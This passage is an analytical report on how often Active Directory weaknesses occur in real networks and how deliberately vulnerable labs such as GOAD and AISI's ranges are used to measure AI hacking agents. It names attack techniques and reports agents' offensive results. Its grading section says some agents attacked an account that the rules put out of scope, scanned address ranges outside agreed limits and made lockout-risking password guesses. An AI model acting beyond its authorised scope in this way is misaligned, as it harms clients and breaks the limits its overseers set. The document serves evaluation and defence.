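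Each of these terms changes the success rate. Suppose a tester with an ordinary account has a 20% chance per day of finding a route to domain admin. The tester will succeed in 20% of one-day tests, 67% of five-day tests and 89% of ten-day tests. If the tester must first obtain an account, and manages it 70% of the time, the five-day rate drops to 47% or less. If the defenders are also allowed to respond, and stop half of the remaining successes, it drops to about 24%. Two firms could therefore report 24% and 89% for the same network without either making a mistake. These numbers are invented, and in a real test the daily chance falls over time because testers try their best ideas first.

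Under their contracts, testers also can't use some routes that an intruder would use, as at Marlow Furniture. For example, a tester who must not risk crashing a server has to find a safer method or give up.

### The published results

Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, publishes summaries of the penetration tests its staff carry out, including *Results of penetration tests in 2022* and *Pentesting results for 2023*. BetaNews' *61 percent of networks vulnerable to low-skilled hackers* covers an older set of these tests. In the United States, CISA (2024) analysed the assessments its teams carried out in fiscal year 2023, the latest year for which it has released results.

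Two companies sell software that carries out penetration tests automatically. Horizon3.ai's *The State of Cybersecurity in 2025* (2025) gives totals from that company's tests, and Vonahi Security's *Top 10 Critical Pentest Findings 2024* (2024) and its 2025 edition rank the other company's findings. Picus Security sells a platform on which customers simulate attacks against their own live networks. *40% of Environments are Vulnerable to Full Take Over* (2024), published by Picus Security, presents the results, and SiliconANGLE's *Nearly half of enterprises tested had passwords cracked in Picus Security report* (2025) covers those for the following year.

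| Publisher | Sample | Region | Starting position | Measure and result | Publisher's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive Technologies, older tests, in BetaNews | 23 companies | Clients of a Russian firm | Inside the network | Full control of the infrastructure: all 23 | Sells tests and security products |
| Positive Technologies, 2022 and 2023 | Probably a few dozen companies a year at most | Clients of a Russian firm | Inside the network | Full control possible: 100% in both years | Sells tests and security products |
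| Black Hills Information Security | 853 tests of all kinds, about 350 of them internal | Clients of an American firm | Inside, with or without an account | Critical fault in certificate services: 52 reports | Sells tests and training |
| CISA | 143 assessments | United States | Includes the break-in, for example by phishing | Success rate of each technique | Government agency with nothing to sell |
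| Horizon3.ai | More than 50,000 automated tests in 2024 | Not stated | Mixed: inside, outside and cloud | Domain compromises: 3,293 | Sells the testing software |
| Vonahi Security | More than 50,000 automated tests in 2024 | Over 20,000 organisations, countries not stated | Inside the network, for the ranked findings | Ranking of critical findings | Sells the testing software |
| Picus Security | Customers' live networks, number not stated | Worldwide | Inside, after initial access | Domain admin within reach: 40% of networks in 2024, 22% in 2025 | Sells the simulation platform |

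Only three of these publishers give a figure for control of a domain or the whole network, and each counts something different. The others mainly report which weaknesses testers find.

### Human testers with several days

Positive Technologies' 100% success rate in internal tests is based on few companies. In 2022 its testers failed to break in from the internet at only one company, which made up 4% of the sample. That implies about 25 external tests, and the 2023 figures imply about the same. If it ran a similar number of internal tests, the true success rate could be as low as 89%. With only ten internal tests, it could be as low as 74%, which would still be very high.

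The testers also had enough time. In 2022 they took five days on average to gain the highest privileges once inside. In 2023, according to Positive Technologies, the fastest project took six and a half hours and the others took one to seven days. In the older tests they usually succeeded within three days, and once within ten minutes. A two-day contract would have ended many of these projects before the testers finished, and the success rate would have been well below 100%.

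"Full control" would also count a tester who reached domain admin through an unpatched server rather than a misconfiguration such as a careless permission. The 100% is therefore an upper limit on the share of these companies in which configuration errors alone would have been enough to gain full control.

The share of companies that a low-skilled attacker could have taken over from the inside is more informative. It was 61% (14 of 23) in the older tests and around 63% in 2023. The testers judged what a beginner could manage; beginners did not carry out the attacks. But the figure separates networks with an easy route from those that only an expert with a week available could take over, and it suggests that more than a third of the companies had no easy route.

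In the 15 months to September 2025, Black Hills Information Security's most common critical finding was weak configuration of certificate services, with 52 reports. Unpatched software came next, with six. The firm writes that a weak certificate services configuration can give an intruder privileged access within minutes.

Black Hills counts 200 internal tests and about 150 assumed-breach tests. Some reports cover more than one test, so these tests produced roughly 200 to 350 reports. If all 52 reports with a critical certificate fault came from these tests, the rate is between 15% and 26%. This falls between InfoGuard's figures for single template faults and Microsoft's estimate for organisations that use certificate services. Black Hills doesn't say how many of its clients use these services.

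Its testers also found 138 networks or parts of networks that did not require signing for SMB, the Windows file-sharing protocol. Signing proves which computer sent a message. Without it, an intruder who receives a user's login attempt can pass it on to a server and get in as that user, without ever learning the password. This is called a relay attack. By the same calculation, between 39% and 69% of the relevant reports included this weakness. A report on more than 250 tests at over 150 organisations, summarised in TechTarget's *Top 10 vulnerabilities attackers exploited most in 2025* (2026), likewise ranks relay attacks and attacks on AD as the main ways testers gained higher privileges.

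Black Hills acknowledges that its data may be biased, and its clients chose to pay for a test. Its results differed little from its earlier analyses at the end of 2022 and 2023, which suggests that these weaknesses are not disappearing quickly.

CISA's clients are more varied, and include federal agencies, private organisations and state, local, tribal and territorial governments, according to its *Cyber Assessments*. But CISA presents its results as a sample attack path, which it builds from the techniques its teams used and how often each one succeeded (CISA, 2023). The path is a composite, so no single network need have had all the weaknesses along it. If phishing and stealing an administrator's credentials each worked in half the assessments, they might never have worked on the same network. MeriTalk reported that the most successful methods in fiscal 2022 were common ones such as phishing,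 but this too is evidence about techniques, not about how many networks were compromised.

### Automated tests and repeat customers

Horizon3.ai's software, NodeZero, compromised 3,293 domains in more than 50,000 tests in 2024. That is at most 6.6 compromises per 100 tests, far below the Russian results, but many of those tests could not have reached a domain controller. In January 2025, the only month for which Horizon3.ai gives a breakdown, 57% of its customers' operations were internal penetration tests. Most of the rest examined systems from the internet, listed exposed machines or audited passwords. If the mix was the same in 2024, NodeZero compromised between 11 and 12 domains per 100 internal tests.

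Repeat testing pushes the rate down further. The median interval between tests was six days. If a customer's domain is compromised in the first test of the year, and the customer then fixes the fault and runs 49 clean tests, that customer adds one compromise and 50 tests to the total. The customer's rate is 2%, although its domain was exploitable when testing began. A rate per customer at the first test would measure prevalence much better, but Horizon3.ai doesn't publish one.

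In one of its case studies, a materials manufacturer ran its first internal test with NodeZero in May 2024. The software started without an account, compromised a domain and gained access to 23% of the company's user accounts. After the company made repairs and tested again, the number of machines that NodeZero could take over fell from 84 to 13. Both tests count equally in the annual total.

There may also be errors in the other direction. A single test of a large company with five linked domains could compromise all five, and weekly tests of a customer that leaves a fault in place could compromise the same domain each time. The 3,293 compromises could therefore come from a large share of Horizon3.ai's customers or from a small group of them.

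The company's speed figures are also easy to misread. It reports that NodeZero took 14 hours on average to reach a "critical impact", and 60 seconds in the fastest case. Critical impacts include domain admin access, but also a compromised machine or an exposed file with sensitive data. Domain compromises made up only 0.4% of the nearly 765,000 critical impacts in 2024, so the 14-hour average is almost no guide to how long it takes to control a domain. Horizon3.ai compares this average with the five to ten days that a manual test of a small network takes. But the average measures only the time to a first success, while the manual figure covers a whole project, including the work after that success.

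NodeZero recorded 21,592 compromises of ordinary domain users, more than six times as many as domain compromises. A single test can capture many users, so this ratio does not compare numbers of networks. Still, it is consistent with an ordinary account being much easier to get than control of the domain.

Vonahi's lists provide some of the evidence on shared local administrator passwords that configuration scans lacked. Both the 2024 and 2025 editions rank reuse of these passwords eighth among ten critical internal findings. The top four findings all let an intruder answer in place of another computer. When a Windows machine can't find a name in the network's address book, it may query other machines nearby, and an intruder on the same network can reply and receive the login attempt that follows. The intruder can then use it to guess the password, or relay it. These weaknesses are in how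 Windows machines look up names, so a scanner that only reads the directory won't detect them.

All ten findings appear in the same order in both years, although the 2024 edition used only the most recent 3,000 tests and the 2025 edition used more than 50,000. That could mean little has changed, or that the order partly reflects severity. A high rank also doesn't mean a weakness is common. Machines open to EternalBlue, the attack on the MS17-010 flaw, rank ninth, yet InfoGuard almost never found the flaw on a domain controller, whereas Vonahi's software can find it on any forgotten workstation.

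*Network Pentest Findings* (2025), a sponsored article in The Hacker News, refers to over 10,000 automated internal tests in the previous year, not 50,000, which makes the sample harder to determine. The larger number may include tests run from the internet. The article lists misconfigurations, weak passwords and missing patches as causes, which matches what human testers find.

### Simulated attacks against running defences

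Picus's customers run simulated attacks in networks where the security software is on and can block them. This makes the results more realistic in one respect, because many published AD attacks work only if nothing on the machine stops the tools. They are less realistic in another, because a simulation follows a prepared script, while a human whose tool is blocked can try something else.

In the first half of 2024, 40% of the environments Picus tested had a path by which an attacker with initial access could become a domain admin. Picus's announcement doesn't give the number of environments. The company describes the data as 136 million simulated attacks, but one customer can run a million simulations, so that figure doesn't show how many environments the 40% is based on.

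It is unclear how much the results improved in 2025, because two reports describe them differently. SiliconANGLE reports that the share of environments with access to domain admin accounts fell from 40% to 22%, and that domain admin compromises fell from 24% to 19%, but it does not explain how access differs from compromise. Quinn, in *Half of All Enterprise Passwords Vulnerable to Cracking*, reports full domain admin compromise in 19% of environments and administrator access in "another 22%". If Quinn is right, the total was 41%, almost the same as the 40% a year earlier. If SiliconANGLE is right, the share nearly halved, either because customers improved their networks or because different customers took part.

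Picus cracked at least one password in 46% of environments in 2025, about twice the share of the year before. The headline of the announcement by Picus Security (2025) misstates this as 46% of enterprise passwords. A company with 10,000 strong passwords and one that Picus cracked would count towards the 46%. The result is still relevant to Kerberoasting because it shows that crackable passwords are common in networks, but it doesn't show that they belong to service accounts with high privileges.

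In the 2026 edition, security controls blocked 69% of simulated attacks overall, but only 37% of simulated actions taken after the attacker had logged in with valid access (Mitchell, 2026, *Picus report finds gaps in post-compromise defence*). Controls blocked noisy actions more often than quiet ones. *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps* (Underhill, 2026) reports that they blocked about 90% of attempts to spread to other machines by starting a service on them, but only about 10% of attempts to look around and collect data. Only 14% of all simulated attacks raised an alert.

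Such controls would detect little when an intruder reads the directory, finds a carelessly granted permission and uses it. They are better at stopping an intruder who must break into ten machines in a row to find an administrator's credentials. Picus also found that controls blocked 79% of simulated attempts to gain higher privileges in 2026, up 24 percentage points in a year, so results from 2024 may overstate how easily the routes that are easier to detect work today.

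These differences explain much of the spread from 7% to 100%. The Russian testers were experts who had days to adapt to each network. Picus's scripts could not adapt and ran against live defences. NodeZero's total includes tests that could not have reached a domain and thousands of tests on networks that the customer had just repaired. A fair comparison would require using all three methods on the same networks.

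### What intruders did once inside

*Total Identity Compromise* (Zorich, 2023) reports that in most of the Microsoft incident response team's cases involving AD, intruders had taken full control of it, often starting from an ordinary user's account. Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025) reports that intruders breached a domain controller in more than 78% of human-operated attacks. In more than 35%, a domain controller was the main machine from which the ransomware spread.

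Microsoft doesn't give the number of cases, and the article promotes a feature of its security software that isolates domain controllers under attack. The article also covers a narrow group of attacks, since it is about ransomware and "human-operated" means that a person directs the attack by hand. Unlike someone who wants to copy one folder, a gang that wants to encrypt thousands of machines at once needs an account that works on all of them and a server that can reach them, and a domain controller provides both.

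Ransomware accounted for 13% of the cases that Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, investigated in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. If 78% of those ransomware cases involved a breached domain controller, they would make up about 10% of all Mandiant's investigations. The share of all its cases involving a breached domain controller could then be anywhere from 10% to 97%, depending on how many of the other 87% also involved one. Calling 78% the rate for "cyberattacks" would be the same kind of mistake as those in Ngo's abstract.

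Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers a different group of victims. The British security company analysed 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025, and 84% of the organisations had fewer than 1,000 employees. The median time from an intruder's arrival to the first attempt to access an AD server was 3.4 hours, down 70% in a year, which implies a little over 11 hours the year before. The figure measures attempts, which can fail, although Sophos (2026) describes it in its press release as the time an intruder takes "to get to the AD server". An ordinary employee's computer also contacts a domain controller every time the employee logs in.

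The median intrusion lasted three days before somebody detected it, so a week-long penetration test gives the tester at least as much time as a typical intruder gets. The median was two days for companies with round-the-clock monitoring by Sophos and five days for those that called for help after an attack.

Sophos traces 67% of cases to "identity-related" causes, meaning that intruders got in through stolen or guessed passwords, phishing, stolen login tokens or the accounts of trusted partners. None of these requires a fault in AD, so the figure does not measure how common AD misconfigurations are. MFA was missing or incomplete in 59% of cases. Positive Technologies gives similarly general causes for the incidents it investigated between late 2024 and autumn 2025, led by poorly separated networks (26%), outdated software (25%) and missing two-factor login (23%).

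What happened between the break-in and the takeover is harder to establish. Zorich lists the AD weaknesses that Microsoft's responders keep finding, with no counts:

- service accounts with far more rights than they need, often as domain admins
- administrator accounts open to Kerberoasting because of a setting that somebody made for a test and never removed
- domain admins who log in to ordinary workstations and leave their credentials there
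- excessive permissions over powerful groups, which Zorich calls one of the most common problems
- old rights of Microsoft's mail server, which often remain after a company has moved its mailboxes to the cloud.

Installing LAPS did not always help either. Some companies that had it still let the whole service desk administer every workstation with personal accounts, and others kept a second local administrator account with an easy password. An intruder could use one of those accounts instead of the one LAPS protected.

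But responders found these faults in victims' networks, partly with their own scanning tool, and the intruders did not necessarily use them. In this respect, Zorich's list is more like InfoGuard's dataset than a record of attacks.

Mandiant's evidence is more direct. In several breaches it investigated, intruders exploited faulty certificate templates to create administrator accounts. Help Net Security describes these accounts as exempt from MFA, and Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) adds that they bypassed regular password changes. Real intruders therefore use the template faults that scanners and testers report. In other cases, intruders emptied the password vaults where companies keep administrators' credentials, taking dozens in a single session. Setting AD permissions carefully would not have protected a company whose vault intruders could open.

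Microsoft's article describes an attack on a small or medium-sized manufacturer. The intruder, who worked with the Akira ransomware, probably came in through the manufacturer's remote-access system. The intruder first tried to collect stored passwords from many machines, which led Microsoft's software to cut off the stolen account the intruder was using. Some time later the intruder obtained a domain admin's credentials, which Microsoft suspects came from machines where the manufacturer had not installed that software. The intruder then logged in to a domain controller, tried to weaken the antivirus settings for the whole company and created two new domain admin accounts.

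So the decisive step is a guess even in a case that Microsoft chose to publish. Missing records are the usual reason. They were the second most common problem in Sophos's cases, after missing MFA. In 42% of cases, Sophos could establish only that the intruder had used a compromised login, not how it was obtained. A company that cannot tell how the intruder got the first login is unlikely to know which AD misconfiguration let them go further.

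### Weaknesses that intruders rarely need

Some weaknesses that are prominent in scans seem to matter little in practice. Unpatched software was the original cause in 16% of Sophos's 661 cases, and investigators could confirm the exact flaw in only 52 cases. About 35 of those 52 involved the same flaw in SonicWall's firewalls. Intruders with a working password mostly don't need a software exploit to get in.

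An old KRBTGT password, common in NVISO's audits, helps an intruder come back after a takeover. The Akira intruder instead created new administrator accounts, which takes less skill. This is only one case, but failing to notice two new domain admins is a more urgent problem than an old KRBTGT password.

None of the incident figures here links a takeover to an account without pre-authentication, or to unconstrained delegation combined with the print spooler. Both attacks work, but an intruder often has an easier option, such as a password in a text file or a domain admin's credentials on a shared server. In two-thirds of Sophos's cases, intruders moved through the network with Remote Desktop, the ordinary Windows program for working on another computer.

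A weakness that rarely appears in investigations can still be dangerous. If every company had the same five routes to domain admin, and each intruder picked one at random, investigators would find each route in only about 20% of cases. A company that closed one would still have four. Investigators can also miss routes that look like normal work. In Positive Technologies' older tests, almost half of the testers' actions were indistinguishable from the everyday activity of users and administrators.

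The figures also cover only networks that somebody had already broken into, and the mix of incidents in such a sample can easily change. Sophos's cases of business email fraud rose fourfold in a year. The company suspects this was because it had begun to offer its investigators by the hour, which let customers afford to look into smaller incidents. Most of the fraud cases involved cloud mail accounts, so their increase alone could have lowered the share of Sophos's cases in which an intruder took over AD.

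For the same reason, Microsoft's 78% doesn't measure the share of companies with an open path. Suppose intruders get into 100 companies, 50 of which have a usable route to a domain controller, and they breach the domain controller in all 50. Most of the other 50 intrusions end on a laptop or two, and only 14 grow serious enough for a security firm to class them as human-operated attacks. The firm would then count 64 attacks, 50 of which (78%) breached a domain controller, although only half the companies had a path. The figure also leaves out intruders whom nobody has noticed, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that the most capable ones can stay inside AD for months or even years.

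## The deliberately vulnerable networks in which AI agents are tested

Researchers mostly test AI agents in networks built to be attacked, so the results depend on which weaknesses the builders chose, how many they added and which defences they left out.

GOAD, a free practice lab maintained by Orange Cyberdefense, is the closest thing to a common Active Directory test for AI agents. At least four research teams have run agents in it since early 2025. Their results range from a single stolen account to control of all three of the lab's domains, both in about two hours.

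### What GOAD contains

The full lab has five Windows servers, three domains and two forests, according to viris' *GOAD (Game Of Active Directory)*, a copy of the project's introductory page. Two of the domains are parent and child, and the third is in its own forest. In *Game Of Active Directory v2*, the lab's creator, a penetration tester known online as mayfly277, lists about 30 features and techniques for trainees to practise. The table groups the main ones.

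| Class | What GOAD contains |
|---|---|
| Passwords | A password identical to the username; a password written in an account's description; a password shared between computers |
| Kerberos settings | Accounts open to Kerberoasting and to AS-REP roasting |
| Delegation | Unconstrained and constrained delegation |
| Permissions | Rights to reset other users' passwords or to change their accounts |
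| Certificate services | Several unsafe templates, and a certificate server open to relay attacks |
| Anonymous access | A shared folder and a list of users that anyone on the network can read without an account |
| Network protocols | File sharing without signing; logins that an intruder can intercept or relay |
| Databases and web server | Linked database servers; a website that accepts uploaded programs |
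| Trusts | Routes from the child domain to its parent, and from one forest to the other |
| Software flaws | Missing patches for flaws such as Zerologon and PrintNightmare |

The software flaws in the last row are not misconfigurations, so an agent could take over part of GOAD without exploiting any faulty settings.

GOAD also includes simulated users. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2025) describes them as generating network activity at least every five minutes. Without them, an intruder waiting to intercept a login would have none to intercept.

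The lab's purpose is teaching. In Help Net Security's *GOAD*, the lab's creator recalls that the firm urgently needed a test lab when the Zerologon flaw appeared, and also had to prepare new penetration testers for internal assessments. The lab's documentation, Orange Cyberdefense's *GOAD*, calls it "extremely vulnerable" and warns users not to copy its configuration into a live network or connect it to the internet without isolation. It adds that anyone who treats the lab as a challenge will find it "too easy due to the number of vulns".

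Ludus' *Game of Active Directory (GOAD)*, a setup guide, repeats the description that GOAD's developers give of the original GOAD lab, "a lab with a maximum of vulns". For a challenge, the developers recommend a separate lab, Ninja Hacker Academy, whose machines are up to date and have antivirus software switched on.

The number of weaknesses matters because an agent needs only one route that works. If an agent has a 10% chance of finding and completing any given route, it will succeed in 10% of networks that have one route, but in 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰) of networks that have 20 unrelated routes. An agent with a high success rate on GOAD might therefore usually fail in a company with only one misconfiguration.

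### Why researchers use it, and what models may remember

Real penetration tests make a poor shared benchmark. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that reports from these tests are confidential and concern the client's own systems. GOAD is free to anyone with a powerful enough computer, scripts install the same weaknesses every time, and an agent that crashes a server does no harm.

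Researchers can also return the lab to its original state between runs, which prevents an agent from benefiting from an earlier agent's progress and appearing more capable than it is. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one model took advantage of the progress a different model had made on the same target.

GOAD's many routes also help researchers compare agents. Most early agents would have scored zero in a network with one difficult route, so researchers could not have told which were promising. In GOAD, they can give partial credit for stealing one account or capturing one machine.

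The popularity of *Game of Active Directory* is a drawback, however. OWASP's directory of practice targets lists it with 7,946 stars, which are bookmarks by users of the code-sharing site GitHub, and its creator has published walkthroughs. Language models are trained on text from the web, so their training data may include which accounts are vulnerable, and even the passwords, a problem researchers call contamination.

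Happe and Cito checked their agent's logs for signs that the models already knew GOAD. They reasoned that a model with prior knowledge would take shortcuts, such as logging in with a password it had not yet discovered, and they found no such case. This check would catch crude memorisation but miss a model that remembered which weakness to look for first and then confirmed it through the usual steps, because its log would look like that of a tester who happened to guess right. They also checked only two models, both from 2024, and later models may have been trained on more text about GOAD.

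Their agent did notice that the usernames came from *Game of Thrones* and guessed passwords on that theme. Anyone who knows the series could do the same, so this is not evidence that the model had read about the lab. But a real company's staff list would rarely contain such a hint.

The risk of contamination is greater when the researcher names the lab, because the model can more easily recall material about it from its training data. In *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration*, dos Santos (2026) told some of the models that they were attacking GOAD and described its layout. The paper does not list contamination among its limitations.

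Some evidence suggests that agents can manage without walkthroughs. Deng and colleagues entered their agent in a 2025 hacking competition with 13 newly released machines, whose solutions stayed secret until the season ended. The agent completed ten and ranked in the top 100 of 8,036 participants. But this doesn't show how much walkthroughs help on GOAD. A direct test would compare the same agent on GOAD and on a copy with the same weaknesses but new names and passwords. Building such a copy should be practical, since the AI security company Dreadnode already maintains a heavily modified version of GOAD, *DreadGOAD*.

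### From one account to three domains

Happe and Cito's agent, Cochise, used OpenAI's o1 to plan the attack and GPT-4o to turn each task into commands. The agent started inside the network with no password but with a list of likely usernames, which stood in for what an intruder could learn about a company's staff online. The researchers gave it advice on using certain tools and told it not to try many passwords against live accounts.

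Happe and Cito counted an account as compromised only if the agent recovered its password or successfully used a stolen hash or ticket. In six two-hour runs, the agent compromised one to three accounts per run and five different accounts in all. More than a third of its commands were invalid, and it left at least five promising leads unexplored in every run. They report no domain takeover. Dos Santos credits the same researchers with a comparison of five models, presumably in a later version of the study.

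Deng and colleagues counted captured machines instead of accounts. They tested Cochise and four other published agents with several models. With GPT-4o, Cochise captured one of GOAD's five machines and the others captured none. With the newer GPT-5, Cochise captured two and the others one each. The researchers' own agent, PentestGPT v2, captured four when it ran on GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning. It captured the same four in all three attempts. A typical run with GPT-5.2 took about three hours and cost $28.50.

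They traced the improvement to planning and memory. A basic agent with GPT-5.2 captured two machines, and better security tools made no difference. The agent captured a third machine when it was given a method for estimating the difficulty of each route, which let it abandon dead ends. It captured a fourth when it also had a database of the passwords and machines it had already found. So an agent that can carry out the individual techniques can still fail on GOAD because it loses track of a long attack.

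dos Santos reports much better results with NeuroSploit, a program that guides a language model through an attack. dos Santos wrote the program and tested it with nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. Each started with an ordinary employee's account and had eight hours. The main measure was the share of 14 categories of attack technique that the agent could confirm with output from its tools. dos Santos also timed how long each agent took to gain the ability to copy password data from all three domains.

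Every model confirmed at least 96% of the categories and took control of all three domains. GPT-6 Astra was fastest, at 118 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 slowest, at 182. A run with Opus 4.8 cost about $112. dos Santos estimates that a junior human tester would need 8 to 16 hours for equivalent coverage.

These agents had far more help than Cochise. NeuroSploit contains 22 sets of expert instructions for single AD techniques and seven for multi-stage attacks, and these instructions cover the categories that dos Santos scored. Without NeuroSploit, Opus 4.8 confirmed 54% of the categories and Opus 4.6 only 21%. No unaided run tried to exploit the certificate faults or the trust between the forests.

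dos Santos concludes that the program around the model matters more than the model itself. On GOAD that seems right, since all nine models did about equally well with the instructions and the three tested without them did much worse. But whoever writes instructions for GOAD can read its list of weaknesses first. The techniques are general enough to be useful elsewhere, yet a real network may have a fault that no instruction covers, or none of the faults that the instructions describe.

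Dos Santos also reports the faulty certificate template in the parent domain, whereas GOAD's creator puts the certificate server in the separate forest. The paper's description of its method implies nine runs without NeuroSploit, but its analysis of failures counts 27. Dos Santos may have altered the lab or run extra tests, but the claim that NeuroSploit with Opus 4.8 found all 31 planted weaknesses depends on an accurate list of what the lab contained.

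### Grading how an agent behaves

Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2025) used GOAD in *PentestJudge* to test whether one language model can grade another's work. They told an agent running GPT-4.1 to become a domain admin in the child domain, starting from a computer next to the lab and using standard testing tools. Human experts and 13 models then graded three of the agent's runs against a list of yes-or-no requirements. Some requirements concerned results, such as reaching a particular machine, and others conduct, such as staying within the agreed limits.

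The best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 85% accurate when measured against the experts' grades. It was much better at judging whether the agent had achieved its objectives than whether it had worked discreetly. All the published scores are for the judges, so they don't show how often GPT-4.1 became a domain admin.

The study does show why researchers need to check how an agent succeeded. In some runs, the agent attacked an account that the lab's setup software had created and that the rules put out of scope. No company would have this account, but a researcher who checked only whether the agent had become a domain admin could have counted a success through it as an attack on AD.

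dos Santos found other conduct that a real client would not accept. Without NeuroSploit's restrictions, Opus 4.8 made four attempts at password guessing that would have locked employees out of their accounts in a live network. It also scanned three ranges of addresses outside the agreed limits.

### What supports the claims of realism

Happe and Cito call GOAD a "real-life" testbed and contrast it with synthetic benchmarks, although GOAD is synthetic too. They argue that realistic tests need account lockouts, attacks that sometimes fail or crash the target, and users whose activity an intruder can exploit. These features make a network behave more like a company's, but they are not evidence that it has as many weaknesses as a company's network, or the same ones.

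The researchers acknowledge that real networks may differ from GOAD, but defend using it because it is an industry-standard training environment. Training environments, however, are meant to cover every important technique, even those that exploit rare weaknesses. The agent's design also suited GOAD. It stopped each command after ten minutes, which was long enough to observe GOAD's simulated users but might be too short to catch an administrator who logs in to a server once a week.

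Deng and colleagues call GOAD the closest approximation to a realistic company network among current benchmarks. They are comparing it with web puzzles and single machines, and the claim is plausible because GOAD requires an agent to combine several techniques across domains. They also say that benchmark results measure specific technical skills and do not predict overall effectiveness in the real world. Elsewhere they are less careful, and infer from the agent's success on the competition's easy and medium machines that it may be ready for "typical enterprise targets". The competition's organisers assign those difficulty grades, and nobody has shown that a medium machine is as hard to break into as a typical company's network.

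Caldwell and colleagues make a narrower claim. They consider the agent's tools a realistic approximation of what a human tester would have, and they describe GOAD's weaknesses as common without giving frequencies.

dos Santos is the most explicit about the lab's limits. The paper lists hardened settings, security monitoring, barriers between parts of the network and staff who respond to incidents as things that real organisations have and GOAD lacks. dos Santos expects success rates in a well-monitored network to be lower, "almost certainly". Size is another difference. In the main domain, NeuroSploit found 23 users, about a hundredth of the average in the PingCastle benchmark. An agent can read 23 accounts at a glance, and in such a small directory an account with unusual rights is easy to spot.

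None of the four teams supports its choice of GOAD with counts of weaknesses in real domains.

### Networks built to measure AI

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses its own test networks, which it calls ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), an agent has to steal data from a protected internal database in 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. The steps include stealing credentials, moving between machines and working out how unfamiliar software functions. AISI estimates in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that a human would need 20 hours to complete all the steps.

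AISI lets agents use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Within that limit, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. AISI later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos was also the first model to solve a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Developers have released stronger models since, so these rates probably understate what current agents can do.

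An agent must be very reliable at each step to finish a long chain. If every step had the same chance of success, an agent that finished 3 times in 10 would succeed at about 96% of steps, and one that finished 6 times in 10 at about 98%. A small improvement in reliability can therefore double the completion rate. But with only ten attempts per model, the difference between three and six could also be due to chance.

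AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once somebody has given it access. The ranges have no active defenders or defensive software, and agents are not penalised for actions that would trigger an alarm. AISI therefore cannot tell whether the model could attack a well-defended network. It plans to add monitoring and live incident response to future ranges, and RAND also recommends tests with active defenders.

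Experts chose the weaknesses in these ranges. AISI describes the ranges as "expert-built" and, in a testimonial in SpecterOps's *Cyber Ranges for AI*, credits the firm with helping to design and build them. SpecterOps's consultants examine many real networks, so their choices probably reflect faults they have seen. But they also had to arrange the faults into a sequence that an agent could complete, and a real company's mistakes may not form one. SpecterOps now sells such ranges to other organisations, so it has a commercial reason to stress their realism.

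Like GOAD, The Last Ones always has a route to the goal. A completion rate therefore measures how often an agent succeeds when a route exists. For companies in general, the calculation is:

success rate = (share of companies with a usable route) × (success rate where a route exists)

An agent that succeeds in 60% of its attempts on a test network would succeed at 30% of companies if half of them had a usable attack route of similar difficulty, and at 57% if 95% did. Active defenders would lower both figures, and a company with several routes would give the agent more chances than the test network does.

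Other new ranges support more cautious conclusions than NeuroSploit. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) introduces an open set of test networks with real web vulnerabilities and internal networks like a company's. The agents completed a substantial part of the tasks, and some changed their attack code to get past a machine's defences. But they missed hidden ways in, their results varied greatly between runs, and they struggled with long chains of steps after the first break-in. The starting conditions may explain part of the contrast, since NeuroSploit's agents had a working account, expert instructions and a lab that its maker had filled with as many weaknesses as possible.

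The 2025 Incalmo study, which dos Santos cites as a demonstration of autonomous attacks across several machines, comes closer to basing its networks on real events. It modelled some of them on published accounts of breaches, including the 2017 theft of data from the American credit agency Equifax. A published breach shows that intruders used a weakness at least once, but not how many other organisations have it. The Equifax intruders got in through unpatched web software, so a network modelled on their attack is a poor test of how an agent would handle Active Directory misconfigurations.

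## Weakness by weakness: test networks set against measured domains

GOAD's documentation lists most of the lab's weaknesses by account, so anyone can look up how often each one occurs in real domains. The comparison also has to cover how many weaknesses occur together, because a lab could contain only faults that real companies have and still be far less secure than any real company if it has all of them at once.

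### How common each kind of weakness is

The table combines the account list from Orange Cyberdefense with the technique list from mayfly277 and gives the closest published measurement for each weakness. "Common" means at least a quarter of domains or organisations, "occasional" means 5% to 25%, and "rare" means under 5%.

| Weakness in GOAD | Closest measurement | Source and likely bias | Verdict |
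|---|---|---|---|
| User open to Kerberoasting | Administrator open to Kerberoasting: 38.0% of domains | InfoGuard Labs; probably high for administrators, but leaves out other accounts | Common |
| Print spooler attack on a domain controller | Spooler reachable: 56.0% of domains | InfoGuard Labs; counts only half of the attack | Common as a setting |
| Unconstrained delegation on a user account | A machine with this setting: more than 25% of companies | NVISO; about 40 clients | Common |
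| An attack that needs a new computer account | Any user can add computers: 68.4% of domains | InfoGuard Labs; little bias, because this is a Windows default | Common as a setting |
| File sharing without signing | 39–69% of internal test reports | Black Hills; paying clients, and some findings cover only part of a network | Common |
| Accounts without pre-authentication | 7.6% of domains | InfoGuard Labs; probably high | Occasional |
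| Certificate template that lets the requester choose any name | 9.6% of domains | InfoGuard Labs; includes domains without certificate services | Occasional |
| Certificate template that one user can modify | Template that anyone can modify: 7.6% of domains | InfoGuard Labs; leaves out templates that only a few people can modify | Occasional |
| Passwords in the shared policy folder | Recoverable Group Policy passwords: 18.8% of domains | InfoGuard Labs; probably high, but may miss other files | Occasional |
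| Missing patches such as Zerologon | MS17-010 missing on a domain controller: 0.8% of domains | InfoGuard Labs; a different, older flaw | Probably rare |
| Rights over other people's accounts and groups | No share of domains | Microsoft's responders call them common among victims | Unmeasured |
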